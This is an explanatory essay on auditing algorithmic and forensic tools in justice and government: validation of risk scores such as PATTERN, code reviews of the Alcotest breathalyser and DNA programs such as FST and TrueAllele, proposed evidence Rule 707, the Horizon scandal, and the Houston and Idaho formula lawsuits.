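Judges also base release decisions partly on things the tool has no record of, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. If they detain the high scorers who worry them most, the high scorers they release will be unusually safe for their scores, and an auditor may wrongly conclude that the tool overstates risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi complain that validation studies often pay too little attention to how outcomes come to be observed. In one of its analyses, ProPublica accounted for time behind bars by counting only the days when a person was free, but that can't show what the person would have done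 if free on the other days.

Arrest is also a poor measure of crime, because police never hear about some crimes and arrest some people who have done nothing. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) made this objection to PATTERN, the risk assessment tool of the US federal prisons, in a submission to the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice’s Continued Review* (2022). The ACLU argued that arrests reflect police priorities more reliably than they reflect crime, and that a large share never lead to a conviction. PATTERN also counts a return to federal custody as reoffending, even though prisons can take someone back for breaking a supervision rule without committing a new crime.

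An invented example shows why this is hard to detect. In each of two neighbourhoods, 30 out of 100 released defendants commit a new crime. Police arrest 20 of them in the neighbourhood they patrol heavily and 10 in the other. A tool that predicts risks of 20 and 10 percent is calibrated to arrests, but it makes people in the first neighbourhood look twice as dangerous, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. An auditor who compares the scores with arrest records will find nothing wrong. The same problem weakens the arithmetical defence of COMPAS, because the 51 and 39 percent in Broward are arrest rates. If they overstate the real difference in offending, part of the imbalance in false positives comes from policing.

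The ACLU wanted PATTERN to predict new convictions, but the Justice Department had said in 2020 that it lacked the data to do so. In September 2023 the federal prison system announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to assemble the conviction data. Using convictions would exclude arrests that didn't lead to one, but it would still miss every crime that police didn't solve.

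### *Ewert v. Canada* and the duty to test

Few people with a risk score could run a study like ProPublica's, especially from prison. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a prisoner won a ruling from the Supreme Court of Canada that the authorities had to do the research themselves.

Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, is serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The Correctional Service of Canada used five tools that assess psychopathy or the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. Developers had built and tested these tools on mostly non-Indigenous people. Results from some of the tools influenced decisions about Ewert's security level, his requests for escorted leave and whether to recommend him for parole.

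Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, thought that cultural bias probably affected the tools, but couldn't say whether the effect was tolerable or profound. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Ewert because he had no evidence that the tools gave false results. The Supreme Court thought this was the wrong test. By statute, the service must take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is as accurate as possible, so Ewert only had to show that it hadn't taken them. The service had known about the concern since 2000. It had studied some other tools for the same reason and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners, but it had done no research on these five.

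This matters for audits generally because the prison service had the scores and prison files needed for a study, and Ewert did not have them. Under the appeal court's rule, the service could have protected its tools by never testing them.

The government had argued that the statute only required it to keep correct records, and two of the nine judges agreed. On their reading, prisoners could have corrected a wrong age or conviction but couldn't have used this provision to demand proof that the tool worked. They would have been in much the same position as Loomis in Wisconsin, who could check his answers but not the score. The majority said that the government's own defense of the tools as objective made it more important to ensure they were accurate.

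Ewert's victory was limited. His constitutional claims failed because he had no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners. The court declared that the service had broken the law and said that, at a minimum, it must research the tools to keep using them on Indigenous people. Any further obligations would depend on the results.

The service's record gave reason to doubt that the research would come quickly. According to the Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v. Canada*, the service had told Ewert years earlier that it would ask an independent body for an opinion, but it never did. In 2005 it closed his complaint with a promise to review its tools. A judge relied on that supposed review when dismissing his first case in 2007, and an appeal court did the same in 2008.

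*Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*, a later study by Lee, Hanson and Blais, compared 653 Indigenous and 1,560 white people with a history of sexual crimes, and checked calibration as well as ranking. Public Safety Canada, the government department that published the study, concluded that the evidence justified using Static-99R, but not the related Static-2002R, to predict sexual reoffending by Indigenous people. Static-99R is a revision of one of the five tools in Ewert's case, and the study did not cover the other four.

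The service was also slow to validate other tools. Canada's auditor general reported in 2022, in *Report 4—Systemic Barriers—Correctional Service Canada*, that nobody had validated the service's main security classification scale since 2012, or ever validated it for Black prisoners specifically. The service was placing Indigenous and Black prisoners at higher security levels at twice the average rate. The Correctional Service of Canada (2023) then retested the scale on Indigenous men.

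### PATTERN and the annual review

The US First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to review and validate the federal prisons' risk tool every year and publish the results. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of approved programmes, and those whose scores put them in the lower-risk group can earn 15. Over a full year of programmes, the difference is about 60 days.

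The points for every answer are public, so anyone can see how each answer affects the score. On the scale that predicts any reoffending by men, turning 41 takes seven points off a prisoner's score, and completing two or three programmes takes off six.

The first annual review of PATTERN, in January 2021, found discrepancies in how the developers had scored, coded and specified the items. The department rebuilt the tool and adopted the corrected version in April 2022. The ACLU said in its submission that the errors had put tens of thousands of people in the wrong category. Reviewers found the discrepancies by checking the tool's data and program files. They might never have found these errors by comparing scores with outcomes, because a tool with a few wrong weights can still rank people fairly well.

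The fourth review is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). It covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019 and follows them for three years. The AUC was between 0.745 and 0.776 for all four versions of the tool (any reoffending and violent reoffending, for men and for women), which is better than most pretrial tools manage. The results for any reoffending by men look less reassuring when divided by race:

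| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 72% | 66% | 66% | 83% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 23% | 41% | 12% |
| Miss rate | 37% | 23% | 39% | 25% | 37% |

In Broward, a high score meant slightly more risk for Black defendants than for white ones, but in the federal data it meant less. Compared with white men with the same score, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend, a gap that had grown since the previous review, and Native American men were 12.5 points more likely to reoffend. Northpointe's defence of COMPAS therefore doesn't work for the federal data, because different base rates can't explain a disparity between people with equal scores. The National Institute of Justice calls the disparity a form of racial bias and its leading concern about the tool. Correcting it is not simple,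 because the violence scale errs in the other direction, with Black men 4.9 points more likely to reoffend violently than white men with the same score.

Some of the good figures are also less impressive when compared with the overall rate. Of the women whom PATTERN rated lower-risk for violence, 95 percent had no violent arrest in the next three years. But that was true of 94.5 percent of all the women, so a tool that rated every woman as lower-risk would have done almost as well.

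The review also did not test the scores that prison staff give people. Everyone in the sample had left prison before PATTERN came into use in January 2020, and the researchers calculated the scores afterwards from old records. The advantage is that the tool can't have influenced who got out, but the test wouldn't reveal mistakes that staff make when scoring prisoners today. The review mentions one scoring mismatch, which is that prisons give education credit to people on a waiting list for classes, while the version the researchers tested does not. The next group of releases would be the first to include people whom staff had scored with PATTERN before they left. In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office to oversee the calculation of time credits, which might catch some scoring errors sooner.

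The Justice Department paid two outside researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to do the review. *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025), a journal article on the tool, isn't an independent check because Hester and Labrecque also worked on it. Outsiders can recalculate the false positive rates in the table above, because the review gives the number of people in each risk category who did and didn't reoffend, by race and sex. To repeat the comparison of people with equal scores, they would need each person's score and outcome, which the review doesn't include.

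ProPublica published records of that kind, along with its calculations, and others have used them since. Chouldechova worked from them, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) re-examined how the reporters assembled the dataset, and *Predicting Crime*, an online statistics lesson, takes students through the original table line by line.

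## Reviewing the source code of forensic software

Forensic software often belongs to private companies, so defendants facing evidence from it have had to fight for the kind of access to program files that PATTERN's reviewers had. An early dispute in New Jersey concerned a breathalyser.

### The breathalyser in *State v. Chun*

New Jersey chose the Alcotest 7110, made by Draeger Safety Diagnostics, to replace its old breathalysers. A court can convict a driver on the machine's result alone, because driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent or more is an offence. Twenty drivers challenged the machine, which led to the New Jersey Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008).

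Draeger refused to disclose the source code under any circumstances. The court had appointed a retired judge to hear the evidence. He proposed a standard protective order and invited the company to join the case, but it declined. After four months of hearings, he found the machine reliable, although no one had examined the code for the defence. Draeger then joined the case, and the Supreme Court sent it back for a code review. The two sides couldn't agree on an independent software firm, so each hired its own.

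The review turned up one error that could change a result. The Alcotest measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell, a small device that reacts to alcohol. A driver normally gives two breaths, which makes four readings. If these are too far apart, the driver gives a third breath, and the machine should report the lowest acceptable reading of the six, cut to two decimal places. But the programmer had set aside memory for only four readings. The second fuel-cell reading got overwritten, and if it was the lowest, the machine reported the next lowest instead. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. These made-up readings show how much it could matter:

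| | Infrared | Fuel cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First breath | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| Second breath | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| Third breath | 0.082 | 0.083 |

The first breath is too far from the others to count. The lowest acceptable reading is 0.079, so the machine should print 0.07, which puts the driver under the limit. Because of the error, it uses 0.081 instead and prints 0.08.

The printed report listed all six readings correctly, so anyone with the right formula could recalculate the result from it. The court ordered the state to do this recalculation for every report with three breath samples and to put it in the record. The court guessed that up to one driver in twenty would ordinarily need to give a third sample.

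Draeger's own expert identified the error, and the programmer responsible then admitted it in testimony. But neither side's experts noticed that the code adjusts for aging fuel cells, which react more slowly. The Alcotest compensates by raising the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading. The adjustment came out only because the programmer mentioned it near the end of his testimony.

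The defendants argued that there might be other hidden adjustments, and two code reviews had not settled the question. The court used black-box tests to reject the argument. The machine gave correct readings for solutions of known strength, and its fuel-cell reading was sometimes higher than the infrared one, which wouldn't happen if the program were always raising the fuel-cell reading towards the infrared one.

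The court concluded that the review had revealed few actual errors, and it admitted Alcotest results on conditions. Besides fixing the overflow, the state had to:

- switch back on a feature, disabled in New Jersey's version, that shuts the machine down after a serious error;
- lock the software so that only the manufacturer can change it;
- have the machine print its software version on every report;
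- notify the public and the state bar association of any future revision;
- recalibrate the machines every six months instead of every year;
- hand over twelve documents about the machine and its operator in every case.

Draeger also had to offer defence lawyers and their experts the same sort of training it gave the state. These conditions probably helped later defendants more than the code review did. A driver who knows which version of the software ran can find out whether it had a known fault without hiring anyone to read code.

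A machine can also go wrong in ways that a review of its source code would not reveal. In 2018 the same court accepted that Alcotest results were unreliable where the state had calibrated machines without a properly certified thermometer.

### How DNA software produces a number

DNA programs are harder to review, partly because their answers are harder to check. Laboratories test DNA at a set of locations, called loci, where people carry different variants, called alleles. Each person has two alleles at each locus. If a sample holds plenty of DNA from one person, an analyst can compare its alleles directly with a known person's. In a sample from a gun that several people have handled, the contributors' alleles overlap, some fail to show up (drop-out), and stray fragments from elsewhere appear (drop-in). Analysts often can't tell how many people contributed, let alone which alleles belong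 to whom.

Probabilistic genotyping programs deal with this by calculating a likelihood ratio. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, a study of a New York program, give the usual formula:

> LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

E is the laboratory's data. Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the sample, and Hd is the defence's hypothesis that an unrelated person did. A ratio above 1 counts against the suspect, and a ratio below 1 counts in the suspect's favour. The program calculates a ratio for each locus and multiplies the ratios together.

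Suppose a smear of DNA from one person is tested at only two loci. At the first locus, the smear has alleles 12 and 14, and so does the suspect. If he left the smear, the laboratory should find those alleles, so the numerator of the likelihood ratio is 1. If 10 percent of alleles in the population are 12s and 20 percent are 14s, the probability that a stranger has that pair is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04. The ratio for this locus is therefore 1/0.04 = 25.

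At the second locus the smear shows only an 8, while the suspect has an 8 and a 9. If he left the smear, the laboratory missed his 9, which the program gives a 2 percent chance. A stranger could have produced the same result with two 8s, or with one 8 and another allele that the laboratory missed. If 30 percent of alleles are 8s, the probability of this result from a stranger is 0.3² + 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.02, or about 0.098. The ratio for this locus is 0.02/0.098, about 0.2, so the combined ratio is 25 × 0.2 = 5.

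New York City's medical examiner described these ratios in words. A ratio from 1 to 10 was "limited" support for the prosecution's hypothesis, 10 to 100 was "moderate", 100 to 1,000 was "strong" and anything higher was "very strong". The suspect's ratio of 5 is limited support. If the programmer had put the chance of a missed allele at 10 percent instead of 2, the combined ratio would be about 19, which is moderate support. If the program left out the second locus, it would report 25, and nothing on the printout would show that evidence in the suspect's favour was missing.

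Real programs do this for mixtures of several people and make far more assumptions. Testers can use samples of known origin to check whether a program's ratio falls on the correct side of 1. They can't check whether the ratio should have been 5 or 19, because it expresses uncertainty and has no true value to compare it with, unlike a breathalyser reading, which a blood test can confirm.

### The order to disclose in *State v. Pickett*

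That difference helped Corey Pickett get access to the code of TrueAllele, a probabilistic genotyping program from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics. In April 2017 two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Pickett and another man a few blocks away and found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. Ordinary DNA analysis linked Pickett to the mask, but the samples from the guns weren't good enough for that method. TrueAllele linked him to the revolver.

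No New Jersey court had yet accepted TrueAllele, so the prosecution asked for an admissibility hearing under the *Frye* test of general acceptance. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code. The trial judge refused, and the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court decided the appeal in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021).

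Perlin objected that the code was a trade secret in a market with at least ten competing groups. He also thought the defence didn't need it, because Cybergenetics had supplied more than thirty validation studies and publications and let people test the program online. Finally, he said the code would take too long to read. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of dense mathematical code, and by his estimate a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years, which is 17,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year.

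But the estimate assumes that a reviewer reads every line with the same attention. Pickett's expert, the systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, wanted to run the program as well as read it, and to consult its design documents and bug reports. A reviewer with that access can start with the changes made since the last validation study, or switch off the routine that decides which data to ignore and see how the results for a known sample change. If this narrowed the review to 2,000 lines, reading them would take 200 hours even at Perlin's pace, or five 40-hour weeks. Targeted review can miss a problem in a part of the program that nobody thought to examine, but even a broad review can miss problems, as it did with the Alcotest's fuel-cell correction.

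Perlin's estimate that reading the code would take eight years ended up hurting his side. Cybergenetics had offered to let a defence expert look at the code on the company's computer, under supervision and video surveillance, taking only handwritten notes. The appeals court pointed out that if reading the code takes that long, such a visit is not a meaningful review.

The court held that a defendant facing novel DNA software can get the code if he shows a "particularized need" for it. A judge should consider:

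1. whether there is a rational basis for making a party try to produce the material, including how far expert testimony supports the request;
2. how specific the request is;
3. how the court can protect the company's intellectual property;
4. any other relevant factors unique to the case.

Pickett met the first requirement largely through Adams's 24-page declaration. In an earlier New Jersey case about a ballistics imaging program, *State v. Ghigliotty*, the same court had set aside a disclosure order because the defendant had offered nothing concrete to show why he needed the algorithms. So a defendant has to find and pay a software expert before seeing any software, which may be a bigger obstacle for most people than the trade secret. On the fourth factor, the court reasoned that a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with, so checking how the code works was the closest available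 substitute.

Pickett's lawyers were specific about what they wanted. Their list is a good guide to what a code review needs besides code:

- the source code of the version used in his case, with any outside code it depends on;
- the documents describing how the company designed, developed and maintained it;
- bug and crash reports, corrections and software updates;
- the inputs, settings and results of the validation studies, including false matches and the version numbers tested;
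- the state laboratory's file on his samples, including the raw electronic data.

The court ordered disclosure of the code and related materials under a protective order and left the details to the trial judge, but it was critical of the state's proposed terms. The state wanted automatic liability of $1 million for any mishandling of the material, even accidental, and $3 million of insurance. A model order for patent cases in the federal court for northern California has no financial penalty and lets experts print parts of the code. Pickett's lawyers had proposed letting the expert use a stand-alone computer, run necessary software and copy relevant lines into a report. Their proposal also barred anyone with a stake in a competing product from seeing the material, and included civil and criminal sanctions for wilfully breaking the order. The court called these protections reasonable.

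The ruling can help prosecutors too. Defendants elsewhere have used TrueAllele to argue their innocence, and the court noted that the state would then have an equal interest in seeing the code. In Pickett's case, the program had not matched his co-defendant.

Eighteen courts had already turned down requests for an independent review of TrueAllele's code, so *Pickett* was a departure. A federal judge in Pennsylvania also ordered disclosure of the code in 2021, in *United States v. Ellis*.

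### The hidden function in New York's program

The best evidence for code review comes from the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner built for its own laboratory. State regulators approved it based on a validation study with 439 mixed samples. The laboratory began using it in April 2011, took it offline almost immediately for maintenance and brought it back in June with changes. For more than five years the office refused to let defence experts see the code, even under a protective order, until a federal judge ordered it to give them access in 2016.

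The experts found an undisclosed function. For each locus, it added up the frequencies of the sample's alleles in each of four population groups. If the total reached 97 percent in any group, the function deleted the locus from the calculation. These totals sometimes exceeded 100 percent, which should be impossible, and the function seems to have been a quick workaround.

At a locus like that, the sample contains nearly every common allele, so a match means little. But if a suspect has a rare allele that isn't in the sample, that is good evidence that the DNA isn't his, and the function discarded that evidence too. The office never told the state commission that had approved the program about the change. An assistant director of the office later swore that the change hadn't affected the method.

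After a judge unsealed the code at the request of ProPublica and a Yale law clinic, Matthews and colleagues ran the program with and without the function on the office's own validation samples. The function deleted data in 104 of the 439 samples, or 24 percent.

They first compared each sample with the people whose DNA was in it, for 1,245 comparisons. Turning the function on changed the verbal label in 36. Three people whom the program had correctly implicated became wrongly excluded, and one who had been wrongly excluded became correctly implicated. Next, they compared each of 40 affected samples with 700 people who had not contributed DNA, for 28,000 comparisons. The label changed in 115, and five comparisons that hadn't implicated an innocent person now did.

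The paper concludes that the function skewed results towards including innocent people, but its table suggests a smaller effect. With the function on, some false matches disappeared and about as many appeared, so the program wrongly implicated someone 23 times either way. Nearly two-thirds of the label changes for innocent people were in their favour. The overall skew was probably mostly in ratios already too low for a shift to change the label. The appeals court in *Pickett* wrote that FST had been overestimating the likelihood of guilt, which makes the problem sound more one-sided than these figures do. The researchers found no sign that the office had meant to disadvantage defendants, and blamed sloppy fixes.

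Several of the authors had also worked on the defence side, including Adams and two who worked for public defender organisations. Jeanna Matthews later filed a brief supporting Pickett. But anyone can repeat the test, because the code is now public.

FST had helped produce evidence in about 1,350 criminal investigations, and defendants had no way of knowing whether the software had dropped a locus in their case. The validation study couldn't have revealed the problem, since the laboratory seems to have added the function that dropped loci after the study was finished. After it had to hand over the code, the office announced that it would phase out FST.

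### STRmix and the case for testing instead

STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, is weaker evidence for code review than FST, although people often mention the two together. The New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division said at the start of its opinion that analysts found coding errors after a court forced STRmix to reveal its code in 2015. Almost fifty pages later, it conceded that testing had detected the errors first, citing a commentary by Duncan Taylor, one of the program's developers, and colleagues.

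The size of the errors is also in dispute. Two computer scientists told the court that a review had found at least 13 coding faults, one of which affected 60 criminal cases and forced laboratories to issue new ratios in 24. According to the opinion, the program produced "false results" in 60 cases, but its footnote cites a newspaper report in which the new and original ratios appeared to be the same. STRmix's makers have said that the corrections were minor and that users found the faults. Adams, who reviewed the code in 2015, said he found problems that he couldn't have learned about any other way, but the opinion doesn't describe them.

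One can reasonably argue that testing is enough without code review. A test checks the whole system and can catch mistakes in the theory, the code or the settings. It also doesn't require anyone to disclose a trade secret. Guidelines from a national working group on DNA analysis call for testing but don't require code review. In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), a Pennsylvania appeals court took this view of TrueAllele, reasoning that scientists can validate a program without seeing its code. In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), a federal judge in the same state also relied on validation in admitting TrueAllele evidence.

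The New Jersey judges had two good replies, the first about who did the testing. Cybergenetics, police laboratories or both had conducted all 36 of TrueAllele's validation studies. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin wrote six of those and advised on the seventh. *Foley* relied on two studies, both with Perlin as an author, and later courts relied on *Foley*, so the many favourable rulings represented much less independent checking than they seemed to.

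Upturn, a technology policy group, pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's samples was newer than every study in the record. Even a study of the same version can miss an uncommon fault. If a bug affects one sample in 500, a study with 439 samples has only about a 58 percent chance of including at least one affected sample, and someone would still have to notice that the result was wrong.

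The first reply supports independent testing more than code review. So does part of the second, since a laboratory could be required to test every new version before using it. But that only works if someone knows there is a new version. FST's function affected almost a quarter of the validation samples, so new tests might well have exposed it, but the office didn't think the change was worth reporting. With change logs, a defence expert would have known where to look. In 2016, a presidential science advisory council asked for independent evaluation of both whether the methods are valid and whether the software carries them out correctly. That seems right, though code review is probably the better place to start for a rarely triggered bug.

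### Proposed Rule 707

Both sides in *Pickett* assumed that the prosecution would present an expert, whom the defence could question. The proposed federal Rule 707 would apply the standard for expert testimony to software output offered in evidence without an expert.

Mondaq's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI Generated Courtroom Evidence* reproduces the beginning of the version of the proposed rule published in August 2025, which applied to "machine-generated evidence". The law firm BLB&G (2026) quotes an exception for "simple scientific instruments". It isn't obvious which instruments would qualify. A thermometer is simple enough. The Alcotest breath tester also looks simple to drivers, but its software contained a correction that two teams of experts missed.

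The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings on the draft and received more than 70 written comments. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that prosecutors and others were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers also supported the draft, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, and worried that parties would use AI to get around the checks that apply to human experts. A few commenters thought there was not yet a problem to solve.

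Most commenters disliked the phrase "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) objected that it would literally cover a computer printout. One submission in a hearing packet from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) argued that the committee should write standards for machines, because judges would otherwise have to translate rules about human witnesses into rules about models and algorithms. People also disagreed about whether a party should always need an expert or whether unbiased validation tests could be enough, which is much the same disagreement as in the TrueAllele cases.

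In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules settled on a compromise that ordinarily requires a party to have an expert but lets a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The revised draft also requires the party to give the other side reasonable notice. It now refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines, and defines the term as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. This definition is still very broad, since even the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine facts, arguably makes a prediction.

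The explanatory note, which lists what judges should ask about a system, doesn't mention source code. That may be sensible for trained models, because reading their code explains little about their behaviour. But it leaves a gap for conventional programs like FST, because a defendant could receive a good account of the published method and never learn about the function that departed from it.

The committee held the revision back to hear from technology experts at its autumn meeting first, partly to decide whether it needed a rule at all. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, by Lawyers for Civil Justice, describes a symposium planned for October 2026 with the same question and a companion rule on deepfakes on the agenda. Jeffrey Bellin's abstract, which Legal Theory Blog posted on 15 October, says the federal proposal did not survive public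 comment, whereas Law360 reports only that officials are moving towards shelving it.

In the meantime, federal judges have Rule 901(b)(9), which lets a party authenticate the output of a process or system by showing that it produces an accurate result. The required showing is fairly weak. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, recounts that a 2025 memo to the committee discussed abolishing the rule but warned that this could cause problems for simple machine evidence.

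### England's presumption and the Horizon convictions

English criminal courts require even less from the party presenting computer evidence. Until 2000, prosecutors using a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in a 1999 act, on the advice of the Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law. Courts then returned to the common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

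The repeal came just as the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon reported shortfalls that sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, couldn't explain. Between 1999 and 2015, courts across the UK convicted more than 900 of them of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that used Horizon data. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs could make Horizon report shortfalls that didn't exist. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed an act that quashed hundreds more.

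In theory, a sub-postmaster could have defeated the presumption with evidence of a fault, but that evidence was in Fujitsu's records of known errors, which the defendants didn't have. They needed the bug reports and change logs on Pickett's list more than the source code. Pickett's test might not have helped them much either, because a sub-postmaster who had no software expert and knew only that the accounts didn't add up would have struggled to show a particularised need.

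In January 2025 the UK's Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates and excluding material that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. The Alcotest is a reason to doubt the breathalyser example, because its software adjusted some readings before printing them.

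## Recalculating government decisions made by formula

The sub-postmasters couldn't redo Horizon's sums, so they couldn't show where a shortfall had come from. Teachers and people on benefits have had the same trouble with formulas that government agencies use to make decisions about their jobs or care. Much of the argument in their lawsuits was about whether they could recalculate the result and find an error.

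To pass the test, an agency has to supply the inputs and the rule, and sometimes data about other people as well.

### Teacher scores in Houston

Houston's school district began rating teachers partly by their students' test results in the 2011–12 school year. In 2012 it made a low score an official reason for not renewing a contract, and it aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, sued in 2014. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) from the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes how the school district's contractor, the software company SAS, produced the scores.

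SAS compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with average growth across Texas for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by the standard error, which measures how far chance might have moved the result. Leaving out many complications, the calculation was:

> index = (average growth of the teacher's students − average growth across the state) / standard error

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five groups. Suppose a teacher's students gain 8 points on average, students across the state gain 10, and the standard error is 1. Her index is −2.00, just outside the lowest group. If correcting mistakes in other schools' results then raises the state average to 10.05, her index falls to −2.05 and she drops into the lowest group, even though her own students' results haven't changed.

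The district acknowledged that the scores depended on each other. It told teachers that it couldn't recalculate one person's score, because SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which would cost money and might change everyone else's results. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith concluded that a teacher could verify her own score only with the data behind all the others. Handing over every student's results would raise privacy problems, so a score of this kind is hard to audit even if the company publishes its method.

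SAS kept the software secret from the district as well as the teachers. The district admitted that it didn't check the scores or pay anyone else to check them, and that no teacher would be able to reproduce a score. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores either, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get.

The district argued that the Constitution doesn't entitle anyone to replicate a score to the last decimal place. Smith replied that SAS calculated the scores to two decimal places, and that a teacher at −2.01 got a different rating from one at −1.99. The district also said that the score was only one factor in a dismissal. A similar argument had worked for Wisconsin in *Loomis*, but Smith didn't believe the district. It had defined ineffective teachers by their scores, and 20 to 25 percent of those teachers had left in each of the three years for which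 it reported figures.

Smith relied on a 1982 precedent involving two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. By the time the controllers wanted to retest the laboratory's urine samples, the samples no longer existed. The controllers had been able to question the laboratory's director about its methods, but the appeals court held that due process required a chance to test the samples. Smith thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because scientists broadly agree on how to detect cocaine, while the district conceded that academics were still arguing about how to measure good teaching.

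The judge didn't order SAS to reveal anything. He accepted the district's argument that due process doesn't empower teachers to put SAS out of business, but said the district couldn't use the company's trade secrets to justify violating teachers' rights. In his view, an agency that makes decisions of this importance with a secret formula that can't satisfy due process should drop the policy, and the formula can stay secret. This seems to put the obligation in the right place, because the Constitution binds the district, and the district chose the contractor.

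The teachers lost their other claims, including one that the scores were too unreliable to have any rational connection with good teaching. Their own expert had agreed that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results, and Smith held that the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. The teachers could therefore go to trial over whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly, but not over whether the scores were worth calculating.

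The teachers and the district settled before trial. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss anyone over a value-added score that the teacher can't independently test or challenge. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs. The local union's president said the agreement ended the practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The disadvantage of this remedy is that nobody found out how many of the old scores were wrong.

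### What was in Idaho's formula

Idaho's lawsuit over care budgets went the other way, with the formula coming out early. Its formula was also much easier to recalculate, because a participant's budget depended on that person's own assessment and a fixed set of dollar amounts. Judge B. Lynn Winmill, in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, his 2016 decision in the case, gave part of one woman's calculation:

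| Step | Amount | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting constant | $24,476.75 | $24,476.75 |
| Her age | −$3,190.68 | $21,286.07 |
| Her living situation | +$8,881.87 | $30,167.94 |

The software made further additions and subtractions in the same way, for needs such as help with feeding or using the toilet.

According to the Associated Press (2016), the state first treated the amounts as a trade secret, then offered to share the information with the 12 people suing at the time if they promised to keep it confidential, but they refused. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Eppink, told Stanley (*Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*, 2017) that the judge ordered disclosure within a couple of weeks of the lawsuit's start in January 2012.

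In June 2016, a *Partial Declaratory Judgment* from the US District Court for the District of Idaho gave any member of the public the right to inspect and copy the budget formulas, the software, data and studies behind them, and the assessors' training manuals. The right covers past and future versions. Houston's teachers had much less access, and the Idaho plaintiffs' experts made good use of what they received.

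They found that the state had built its formula from very poor data. The department started with records for 3,512 participants and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. In another 643, the Medicaid number matched nothing in the state's systems. Others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one that listed a $24 million budget for a participant. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733, a loss of 79 percent from the original number. Winmill put the loss at 66 percent, probably because he started counting after the first 1,300 records were discarded. One region of the state was also substantially underrepresented.

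A participant who recalculated their own budget would have noticed none of this. Their total would have matched the state's, because the fault lay in the dollar amounts. The plaintiffs needed the development data and experts to find it, and Eppink estimates that the experts cost them about $50,000. When Eppink asked officials under oath how the programme got from an assessment to a budget, each said that somebody else would know.

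The department defended its sample as large enough to be statistically significant, and pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget. Winmill thought the average was of little help to participants who were far from it. The department's own staff estimated that the formula gave too little to 10 to 15 percent of participants, or between 360 and 540 of the about 3,600 people in the programme. The department had never checked the actual number, and it hadn't recalibrated the formula annually, although it knew it should. Its programme manager said that lawyers had advised it to stop testing and improving the tool during the lawsuit.

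Before the state abolished a form of human review, reviewers raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered. The same share of all budgets wasn't necessarily too low, because people who ask for a review probably have better grounds than most.

Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily. He was almost as critical of the appeals process. A participant could get a higher budget only for reasons of "health and safety", a term nobody had defined, and people who lost the first stage of review didn't learn why. Nearly 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian, and the state didn't pay anyone to help with an appeal. One service coordinator testified that most of her clients couldn't read the budget notice.

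He therefore ordered the department to produce four plans. It had to find a suitable helper for everyone before confirming a cut, define "health and safety", and improve the formula and test it regularly. The fourth plan concerned access to a booklet.

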